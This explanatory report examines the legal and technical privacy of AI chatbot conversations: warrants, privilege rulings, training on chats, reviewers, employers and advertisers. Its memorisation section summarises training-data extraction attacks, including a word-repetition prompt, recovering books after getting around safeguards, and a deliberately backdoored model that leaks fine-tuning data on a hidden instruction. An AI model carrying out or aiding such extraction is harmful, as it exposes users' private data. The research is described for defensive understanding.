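Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both prompts and replies are electronic communications under federal privacy law, because courts have treated data that passes between a browser and a website that way for more than 20 years, even though only a computer receives it. Courts have also counted search terms as content. A federal agent who sought a warrant for ChatGPT records in 2025 cited the same law, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording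 from an earlier application.

This is a good argument, but few judges have considered it. On 3 December 2026, in the Tumbler Ridge litigation discussed below, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. A provider could still succeed with a fuller argument in another case.

Whether the Act covers chatbots matters most in private lawsuits. If it doesn't, the Act can't stop an opponent from getting conversations directly from the provider, or the provider from handing them over voluntarily. OpenAI already tells lawyers how to serve it with civil subpoenas. OpenAI (2026) says it will produce only what the law permits and will notify the user where it can. It may also object if the lawyers haven't first tried to get the data from the user.

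### When police ask the provider

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant based on probable cause to conduct a search. Under the third-party doctrine, however, courts have held for decades that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records. If the doctrine applied fully to chatbots, the Constitution wouldn't protect conversation histories held by providers.

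The Supreme Court has been narrowing the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter* (2018), it held that the Fourth Amendment protected months of phone location records. In *Chatrie*, in June 2026, it ruled 6–3 that police also conduct a search when they obtain a person's location history from Google. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) point out in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that the Court compared this history to emails and documents, which "a user reasonably views as his own". They also cite *Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that police need a warrant for the contents of emails.

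A chatbot conversation is closer to an email than to a location record, so the case for requiring a warrant is strong. But the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on prompts, and whether a warrant is required could depend on how the service is designed. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers warn that a user who connects several outside tools to a chatbot may have a weaker claim to privacy, because more companies can see the data.

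OpenAI's rules require US authorities to get a warrant or its equivalent for the contents of conversations. A subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for a name, email address or payment details. According to Pfefferkorn, xAI's policy is less clear because it accepts "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

Police can also use a conversation to identify an unknown person. In 2025, federal agents in Maine were investigating a child exploitation suspect whom they knew only by username. The suspect told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT an unrelated question, what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and shared the reply. The agents obtained a warrant that described the user by the prompt, the reply and an approximate date, and ordered OpenAI to provide identifying details.

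The Congressional Research Service describes this demand as a possible "reverse" warrant, in which investigators start with data and look for a suspect. Stanford CIS (2025) considers it properly limited to one user. A demand to identify everyone who asked a chatbot about, say, a particular address would be more worrying. Pfefferkorn notes that after Google began to comply with warrants for all phones near a crime scene, these grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received. OpenAI's policy requires police to identify the account "unambiguously", which should rule out such broad demands if OpenAI follows it.

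The providers' reports show that government requests are rising quickly from a low base:

| Provider and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

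The most recent figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of 75 requests, covering 84 accounts. It disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic complied with both requests for content, which covered eight accounts, and with seven of 20 requests for account data.

These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but they don't include civil subpoenas or searches of users' devices. US law also limits companies to reporting national security requests in broad ranges, so OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 for late 2025.

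The rules are stricter for OpenAI's users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, who get the service from an Irish subsidiary. According to OpenAI (2026), Irish police need an order authorised by a judge before the subsidiary discloses any user data, except in an emergency. This requirement covers even names and email addresses, which police in the United States can get under a lower standard. American police who want a Dublin user's conversations must normally go through the Irish authorities, although OpenAI may answer a foreign demand directly if Irish and EU law allow it.

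### United States v. Heppner

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, with defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. He pleaded not guilty. In 2025, after learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on the facts, the law and his possible defences. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home that November.

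In *United States v. Heppner*, Heppner's lawyers claimed that two legal protections kept the documents from prosecutors. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims. He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question.

Attorney-client privilege covers a communication only if it meets three conditions:

- It is between a client and a lawyer.
- The client intended it to be confidential and kept it so.
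- Its purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice.

Claude isn't a lawyer, so the documents failed the first condition, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim. He also found that Heppner couldn't have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect conversations, use them for training and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

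Rakoff said the third condition was harder to decide. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them, but conceded that they hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude tells users it can't provide formal legal advice. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards couldn't make them privileged. Rakoff held that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic.

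Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff followed earlier rulings by the federal appeals court above him, which limit the protection to material prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request. Heppner had written the documents on his own, and his lawyers admitted that the documents didn't reflect their strategy at the time, although they influenced it later.

The finding on confidentiality has drawn some of the strongest criticism. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI tools for courts, argue that Rakoff treated software as if it were a person. Email and cloud storage companies have similar terms, and using their services doesn't destroy a document's privilege. They think he should have asked whether the information was already privileged and, if so, whether typing it into Claude gave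 up the privilege.

Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend the ruling in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. They reply that a model trained on users' conversations could later repeat a distinctive passage to someone else, although they accept the risk may be very small. They also doubt that Rakoff could have decided the work-product question differently without departing from the appeals court's rulings.

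The critics have the better argument on confidentiality. In *Chatrie*, a case about police searches rather than privilege, the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim that people give up their privacy by storing personal records with a company. *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (Mukhi, Kolodner et al., 2026) also notes that Rakoff didn't discuss whether Heppner had opted out of training or whether anyone at Anthropic would ever have read his chats. Heppner's claim that his chats with Claude were themselves privileged would still have failed, because Claude isn't a lawyer.

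### Warner v. Gilbarco and later rulings

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in a civil case. The plaintiff, Warner, was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer, Gilbarco, and had used ChatGPT to answer legal questions and draft filings. Gilbarco demanded all records of her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she objected that the company "cannot discover what I think".

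Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti agreed with Warner. The federal rules for civil cases protect material that a party prepares for litigation, and Warner was doing her own legal work. A party loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Patti held that Warner had done neither by typing her material into ChatGPT, because AI programs "are tools, not persons". He added that accepting Gilbarco's argument would remove the protection from almost any document written with modern software.

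Two other courts have followed this approach. In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado protected the AI work of another plaintiff who had no lawyer, but made him say which tool he had used (*Morgan v. V2X*). In June 2026, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for every ChatGPT prompt, upload and reply that the defendant, who also had no lawyer, had produced for the case (*Assini v. Hayward*). The judge considered *Heppner* and chose to follow *Morgan*, according to *AI on Trial in New York*, an article by Midpage, which sells AI tools to lawyers.

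Courts have also protected lawyers' own prompts. Colorado Lawyer describes copyright suits against OpenAI and Anthropic in which the plaintiffs' lawyers had tested the companies' chatbots. Judges let the lawyers withhold their prompts and the replies, except those they used in their legal complaints.

| Case | Who used the AI system | Kind of case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Criminal | No protection |
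| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Civil | Protected |
| *Morgan* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Civil | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Assini* | Defendant without a lawyer | Civil | Protected |
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI* | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Civil | Protected, except for material used in the complaint |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone without a lawyer does the work a lawyer would otherwise do, so courts can protect their notes for the same reason they protect a lawyer's. Heppner had lawyers, but they hadn't asked for the documents. Rakoff suggested that if they had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when helping a lawyer understand a client's finances. No court in these cases had to decide that question.

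The provider's terms also matter, but courts give them different weight. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, while Patti protected chats with an ordinary public version of ChatGPT. The *Morgan* court protected the plaintiff's own work but let either side put confidential information from the case into an AI tool only if the contract barred the provider from training on it or sharing it unnecessarily, and the user could have it deleted. The court accepted that this ruled out most consumer chatbots. A business account with such a contract should be easier to defend than the accounts in *Heppner* and *Warner*, but neither ruling dealt with one.

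The rulings are harder to reconcile when a person has a lawyer in a civil case but consults a chatbot without the lawyer asking them to. The civil rule protects what a party prepares for litigation, so the conversations would probably be protected under *Warner*, but probably not under Rakoff's reasoning. These are all trial court decisions, which other courts are free to reject.

Timing may matter in criminal cases too. In June 2026, a Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Kim, a securities fraud defendant who said he had used AI for "case-related research". The judge allowed him to claim privilege over particular items later, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski.

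Most conversations have no connection to a lawsuit, so none of these rulings protects them. When the nurse asked whether to appeal, she may not have expected to go to court. In that case, the hospital could argue that even the *Warner* rule doesn't cover her chat.

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using the service. OpenAI didn't alert the police to the banned account, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the town he was "deeply sorry" for not doing so.

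Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence. The dispute is partly about how ChatGPT answered the attacker, who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems. Her conversations are therefore evidence against the company as well as a record of her own behaviour.

OpenAI argued that the court should keep the logs sealed because of British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). US courts generally keep their records open, so OpenAI had to give specific and compelling reasons for secrecy.

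Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI hadn't justified sealing the conversation logs. The Canadian police had not asked her to seal them, and British Columbia's government opposed sealing. Nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest during the month or more that the requests were pending, and she found OpenAI's reference to the province's privacy law too vague. She called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations.

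On 8 December, Corley ordered the release of the logs, with narrow redactions that the victims' side had requested. The redacted passages include advice on making explosives and other weapons. She gave the two sides 14 days to discuss a limited proposal for filing those passages under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's replies to such prompts are central to the case.

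The privacy interests here were unusually weak, since the attacker is dead and much of the material was already public. A living user with no part in a crime would have a stronger argument for sealing, but would mostly depend on the provider to make it, as in the copyright case.

### Should AI conversations have their own privilege?

Altman has proposed a legal privilege for conversations with AI, like those for talking with lawyers, doctors and therapists. According to Colorado Lawyer, he warned in 2025 that people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach without the confidentiality a human professional would owe them, and that their conversations could become evidence in court.

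The case for a privilege is that people who can't afford a lawyer or a therapist may ask a chatbot the same questions and give it the same facts. Under current law, those chats may not be confidential the way a wealthier person's questions to a lawyer are. The *Warner* rule helps people who represent themselves in court, but not someone who asks about a drinking problem that later comes up in a custody dispute. As more people learn that courts can obtain these chats, some may stop asking for help they need.

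Opponents reply that privileges protect relationships, and that a chatbot can't have the right kind of relationship with a user. Rakoff quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege rests on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot's provider has no comparable duty to its users, and may study their conversations or train on them for its own benefit.

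Privileges also keep relevant evidence out of court. The usual justification is that people wouldn't speak openly to a lawyer or therapist without one, so the evidence wouldn't exist anyway. That is less convincing for chatbots, since hundreds of millions of people already use them without a privilege. A broad privilege for chatbot conversations could also cover much that has nothing to do with advice, such as a fraudster's drafts of false invoices.

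The Tumbler Ridge case shows why it matters who would control the privilege. A client can normally waive attorney-client privilege, and the lawyer can't use it to hide their own mistakes. If an AI provider could invoke the privilege, it could withhold the records that injured people need to sue it. Altman's company would benefit from that version, which is a reason to examine the details of any proposal.

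A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Legislators could let users, but not providers, withhold conversations in which they sought legal, medical or psychological help, with exceptions for planned crimes and for claims against the provider. Courts would still have to decide which conversations qualify, which could be difficult when one long chat covers both a tax form and a marriage.

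## What happens when conversations are used to train models?

Many providers use stored conversations to improve their models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its replies, and everyone who later uses the model gets the adjusted version. A stranger might then be able to extract one user's text from the model, even if the stored conversation is deleted after training.

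### How a log becomes training data

Providers publish few details. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six American developers, found that none of their policies explained how the company stores and processes chats before training. Published research describes the general steps, although each company's version will differ.

The provider first selects the logs it may use, leaving out those from most business accounts and from users who have opted out. Software then filters out spam, duplicates and low-quality exchanges. Next, the provider may replace identifiers such as names and phone numbers with placeholders. Of the six developers, only Microsoft said it strips specific kinds of personal data from chats before training. Anthropic said it trains its models not to repeat personal data, which is a weaker protection because the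 data is still used in training.

The provider can then use a log in several ways:

- **As example text.** The model practises predicting a good reply, one token at a time. If the nurse's chat about her disciplinary letter became an example, the model would practise producing the chatbot's answer, which may restate her facts.
- **As a rating.** If she gave an answer a thumbs-down, the provider can use that to train a second model that scores replies. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score well.
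- **As a source of tasks.** The provider can turn her question into an exercise, perhaps with an invented letter. The model attempts it many times, and software or a person grades the attempts.

Conversations used as example text carry the most direct risk, because training rewards the model for producing their exact words. A training exercise that uses an invented letter carries much less risk. Users normally can't find out which way their chats were used.

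### Defaults and opt-outs

King and colleagues read 28 documents, mostly the versions in effect in May 2025, and concluded that all six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default. They also considered a change that Anthropic announced that August.

| Developer and chatbot | Training on consumer chats in 2025 | Way to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Policies silent; a notice in the chat said content may help improve AI models | None stated |
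| Anthropic (Claude) | On by default from September 2025 | Setting |
| Google (Gemini) | On by default | Setting, but not clearly explained |
| Meta (Meta AI) | On by default | No clear route |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | On by default, but not for the contents of uploaded files | Setting |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On by default | Setting |

The finding is weakest for Amazon because it depends on that one notice. The study is also inconsistent about Google. Its summary table lists an opt-out, but the text says Google offers no clear way to opt out. More generally, a privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it actually does.

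King and colleagues concluded that four of the six developers also appeared to train on children's chats. Google used chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they agreed. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't allow people under 18 to have accounts.

Business customers' conversations are usually excluded from training by default. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying organisations get privacy automatically and consumers have to ask for it.

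Few people change a default they don't know about. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues consider this label a way to make users feel guilty for refusing. Nezhad and colleagues cite research showing that people have trouble finding this switch or using it effectively. In their ten-person experiment, they put a shortcut to the switch beside the message, and participants became more aware of the option and used it more.

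Users can also avoid training for a single conversation. According to King and colleagues, OpenAI and Google don't train on temporary chats.

### Anthropic's 2025 change

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had "explicitly opted in". It then began training on them unless the user refused. Existing users saw a pop-up with permission already switched on. The new terms covered new chats and any old chats that a user resumed.

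The same choice determined how long Anthropic could keep the data. King and colleagues report periods of 30 days for people who refuse and five years for everyone else. The five-year period applies to de-identified training copies, not to the chats in a user's history. A user who lets Anthropic train on a chat can't also require it to delete the training copy after 30 days.

### How a model memorises text

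A model memorises training text when it retains the text closely enough to reproduce it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) defines a passage as *extractably memorised* if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it. Many experiments use an easier test, in which researchers give the model the real beginning of a passage and check whether the model completes it. A model can pass this test even on text that someone without the training data would not know how to prompt for.

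Models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated in their training data. Each time a model processes a passage, training adjusts the parameters slightly to make those words more probable. Adjustments for millions of other texts soon blur the effect of a single appearance, but the effects of 100 appearances add up. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

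Larger models have more room for details that don't help them predict other text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) compared models of different sizes from the same family and found that each tenfold increase in size raised the share of test passages a model could complete by about 19 percentage points. The test deliberately included many passages that were repeated in the training data, so this doesn't mean that a large model memorises a fifth of that data.

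It couldn't. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold:

8 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits, or about 3.6 gigabytes.

Developers train models of this size on trillions of words, or tens of thousands of gigabytes of text. Most passages therefore leave no recoverable copy in the model, but repeated or very unusual ones may.

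The nurse's letter would probably appear only once in a training set. But if she had pasted it into 20 chats while revising her appeal, a filter that removes only exact duplicates could miss the different versions. The same could happen to a confidential template that hundreds of employees paste into their personal accounts.

### Early extraction attacks

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a language model can reproduce text from its training data in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They had GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of passages, picked 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. One contained a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on public web pages, so the attack recovered personal information but not private chats.

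In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating and sometimes produced training text instead. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages this way for about $200. *GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen et al., 2026) cites the attack as an example of how cheap extraction can be. The attack worked on a model that is now several generations old, and OpenAI blocked such requests after the researchers reported the flaw.

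### What researchers have recovered since 2025

The strongest recent results concern text from books, which also circulates on the web. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, and about three quarters from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to get around any. They recovered only about 4% from GPT-4.1. These results show that the safeguards on deployed models don't reliably prevent extraction. But a famous novel may appear in the training data many times, in whole copies and in quotations, so the results are weak evidence about whether someone could extract a letter that appears once.

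Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, and it is closer to what happens with chats. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted freely downloadable models with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The models often produced examples from their later stages of training. Many of these had the same content in slightly different words, so tests that look only for matching text would underestimate the leakage. However, this training data consisted largely of exercises, not consumers' private conversations.

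*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a more hostile case, in which the attacker is the creator of the original model. The researchers trained models to reveal later training data in response to a hidden instruction. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples, as an unsuspecting business might do with its customers' questions. They recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word by sending messages to the fine-tuned models. The attack requires a deliberately sabotaged model, so it mainly concerns wrapper apps and companies that fine-tune models from sources they don't trust.

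Nobody appears to have publicly shown that they recovered a private consumer chat from the parameters of a deployed AI model. The nearest well-known case is Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot whose developer had used people's private KakaoTalk messages. Nezhad and colleagues note that critics accused it of leaking details such as addresses and bank accounts. But South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2021 that Lee Luda took its replies from a database of about 100 million real messages. The chatbot could therefore leak a message that its model had not memorised.

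The lack of a public example is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders don't have the private logs. If a model produced a convincing disciplinary letter, they couldn't tell whether it was real or invented. A provider could test this much better by planting invented secrets in its training chats and trying to extract them. The evidence so far suggests that the risk to a typical chat is low, but providers haven't shown that it is zero.

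### Differential privacy

Removing names reduces the damage if a model memorises a chat, but it doesn't limit how much the model can memorise. Differential privacy limits memorisation through a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record can change the result of training only slightly.

Suppose *D* is a training set that includes the nurse's chat and *D′* is the same set without it. *M* is the training process, which involves some randomness, and *S* is any group of models it might produce. The process is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*:

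Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits the influence of one record, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

For example, an attacker has a test that examines a model and guesses whether the nurse's chat was in its training data. Suppose the test wrongly answers "yes" 5% of the time when the chat wasn't there. If δ is small enough to ignore, the formula limits how often the test can answer "yes" when the chat was there:

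| ε | Highest possible rate of correct "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% × 1.105 ≈ 5.5% |
| 1 | 5% × 2.718 ≈ 13.6% |
| 8 | 5% × 2,981, which is above 100% and so sets no limit |

At ε = 0.1, the attacker learns almost nothing. At ε = 8, this calculation doesn't rule out a perfect test, although real attacks are often much less accurate than it allows.

To get the guarantee, developers usually limit how much any one record can adjust the model's parameters, then add random noise to the combined adjustments. The noise hides individual contributions but also makes it harder for the model to learn. Google trained a small language model, VaultGemma, this way in 2025 and reported an ε of at most 2. It found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

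The protection also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a user's conversation history may be much longer. The standard rule for a group of records multiplies ε by the number of records. A strong guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one conversation therefore becomes ε = 7.5 for a history of 75 conversations, the median in Zaman and Hoque's study. To protect people fully, a provider would have to treat each user's whole history as one record, which requires more noise or many more users.

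King and colleagues think developers still need technical measures such as differential privacy, along with clearer policies and consent. Some developers describe removing names and separating chats from accounts, but these steps don't provide the guarantee that differential privacy does.

### Why deleting a log doesn't change the model

If the nurse deletes her chat before the provider selects its training data, the chat shouldn't be included. If she deletes it afterwards, the provider can erase the log, but the model keeps the changes from training. Training spread her letter's influence across many parameters and mixed it with the influence of other texts, so no particular group of parameters holds the letter.

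Switching off training has the same limit, since it affects future training but not existing models. A de-identified copy may also remain in the training collection.

To be certain of removing a chat's influence, a provider has to retrain the model without it, starting from a version that never processed it. Retraining a large model for each deletion request is far too expensive. A provider could collect requests and leave those chats out of its next model, but people could keep using the old model in the meantime.

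Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so it no longer produces particular text, which takes less computation than retraining it. Shen and colleagues list these methods alongside data cleaning and differential privacy as common defences. But unlearning can hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' parameters with less precision, a routine way to reduce the memory needed to run a model.

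A provider can also block a model from answering certain questions. This may stop ordinary users from getting the information, but the information is still in the model.

Regulators can order a company to delete a model. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete both personal data they had used improperly and the algorithms they had built with it. As of their 2025 study, the commission had not taken such action over privacy against a developer of large language models.

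### The Copenhagen enzyme dispute

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched a large database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, the agents found a group of these enzymes encoded beside long stretches of repeated DNA. Anthropic compared the repeats to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

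Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzymes, which his team had studied for four years without publishing its findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, the team had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information "to train future versions of the models".

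Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It denied having trained Claude on "user transcripts" and said its molecular biologists couldn't see them, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* also reports.

Some headlines described the affair as theft, but in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre says he can't tell whether his unpublished work contributed to Claude's result. In the same article, he says that Claude could access his team's Google Drive and Slack messages, and that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre said he would stop using Claude and advised others to look for alternatives.

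His firmer objection is to the phrase "autonomous discovery". He argues that people had given Claude a narrow problem and a dataset that experts had already prepared. Even if Claude reached the result without help from his work, he would call it AI-assisted science.

There is a good case that Claude found the enzymes independently. Both groups were studying enzymes in viral DNA, so they could have noticed the same pattern separately. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says that records of the search show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. It also links this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general.

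That evidence explains how Claude could have found the enzymes without Mestre's work, but it can't show what the model had already learned. A model trained on his notes might also examine the DNA and pick out the repeats, but with a better idea of what was worth reporting. The report's six authors all work for Anthropic.

Anthropic's reply is also hard to reconcile with its published terms, which since 2025 have allowed it to train on chats from consumers who don't opt out. The company may not have used any such chats for this model, or "user transcripts" may have a narrower meaning than it seems. Mestre can't check either possibility. Published reports also don't establish what type of account his team used or whether it had allowed training, which would determine what Anthropic was permitted to do.

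An independent auditor could search the training data for the team's files and distinctive phrases. Outsiders could run a weaker test by turning off web access and asking the version of Claude that did the search what "jumbotrons" are in viruses. A correct answer would suggest that the team's unpublished material had reached the training data. A wrong answer would prove little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat its vocabulary. The test won't work on future models because news reports around the world have now used the nickname.

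Mestre has asked for explicit consent instead of unclear defaults, and for data a model uses to answer a question to be kept separate from data used to train it. He also wants researchers to be able to audit which connected services an AI agent can open. The audit would help check access to services like Drive and Slack, but someone would still have to inspect the training data to confirm that a provider had kept the two kinds of data separate.

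## Who else may read, use or buy the conversations?

Stored conversations can reach other people without a break-in or a court order. Providers pay people to read some of them, employers can search accounts they pay for, and advertising systems use conversations to decide who sees an advert. If a provider goes bankrupt, it may try to sell the conversations.

### Human reviewers

Quality reviewers rate a chatbot's answers so the provider can train it to write better ones. Safety reviewers read conversations that software has flagged as dangerous or against the rules.

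Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, using leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for quality review. They read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and criticise the replies, partly so that ChatGPT will flatter users less. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they see the conversations, but admits that sensitive details can get through.

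The reviewers may also see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which appears above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. OpenAI removes personal details with a model called Privacy Filter, but warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers or remove too little when it has limited context. A summary that mentioned the nurse's town and specialty could also help a reviewer identify her.

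In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that nobody hacked anything and that human rating is a standard part of training a chatbot. The main objection is that users don't know about it. When 404 Media, Cox's publication, asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, and pointed to a help page only after the article appeared. Gemini displays a line about human review. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models, but says it does so only for users whose settings allow it and removes account identifiers first.

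On 16 September 2026, two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in a proposed class action, which would also cover many other people. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that they allege OpenAI misled users about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer to the suit.

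The alleged number is plausible. If 500 contractors each read 50 conversations a day for 250 working days, they would read about 6 million a year, a tiny share of the conversations of more than 900 million users. It is less clear whether users agreed to this. OpenAI's terms let it use chats to improve its models, but users could easily take that to mean that only software processes their chats.

European law is stricter about informing users. In September 2025, the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore had to tell European users about the contractors, whether or not it removed the users' names. The court wasn't ruling on OpenAI, but the argument follows closely from the court's reasoning.

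Safety review can have more serious consequences for the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that if its software detects someone planning to harm others, a small trained team reads the conversation. The team can ban the account and tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said at the time that it didn't report self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A user who opts out of training can avoid most quality review, but not safety review.

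### Employers

An employer's administrators may be able to read an employee's chats without opening the employee's account. OpenAI's compliance interface lets Enterprise customers copy conversations into other software, which can search them for leaked secrets or evidence in a dispute. Microsoft's Purview and Google's Vault similarly let organisations search employees' Copilot and Gemini conversations. The employer may therefore still have a copy of a chat after the employee deletes it.

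US employers can generally read accounts they provide, especially if they have warned staff. European employers must meet more conditions. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had read his private messages in a work account, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had told him about the monitoring beforehand.

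If the nurse used a personal ChatGPT account, the hospital's administrators couldn't read her conversations through the account. But if she opened it on a ward computer, monitoring software there could still record what she typed for the hospital.

### Advertisers

Meta and OpenAI use conversations to choose adverts. They can do this without showing advertisers the conversations, because the advertiser supplies the advert and Meta's or OpenAI's software selects who sees it.

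On 16 December 2025, under terms it had announced that October, Meta began using what people type or say to Meta AI, along with other information, to choose posts and adverts on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's own example, someone who chats about hiking might see adverts for boots. Meta said it would not choose adverts from conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It gave users no setting to turn this off, and it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch.

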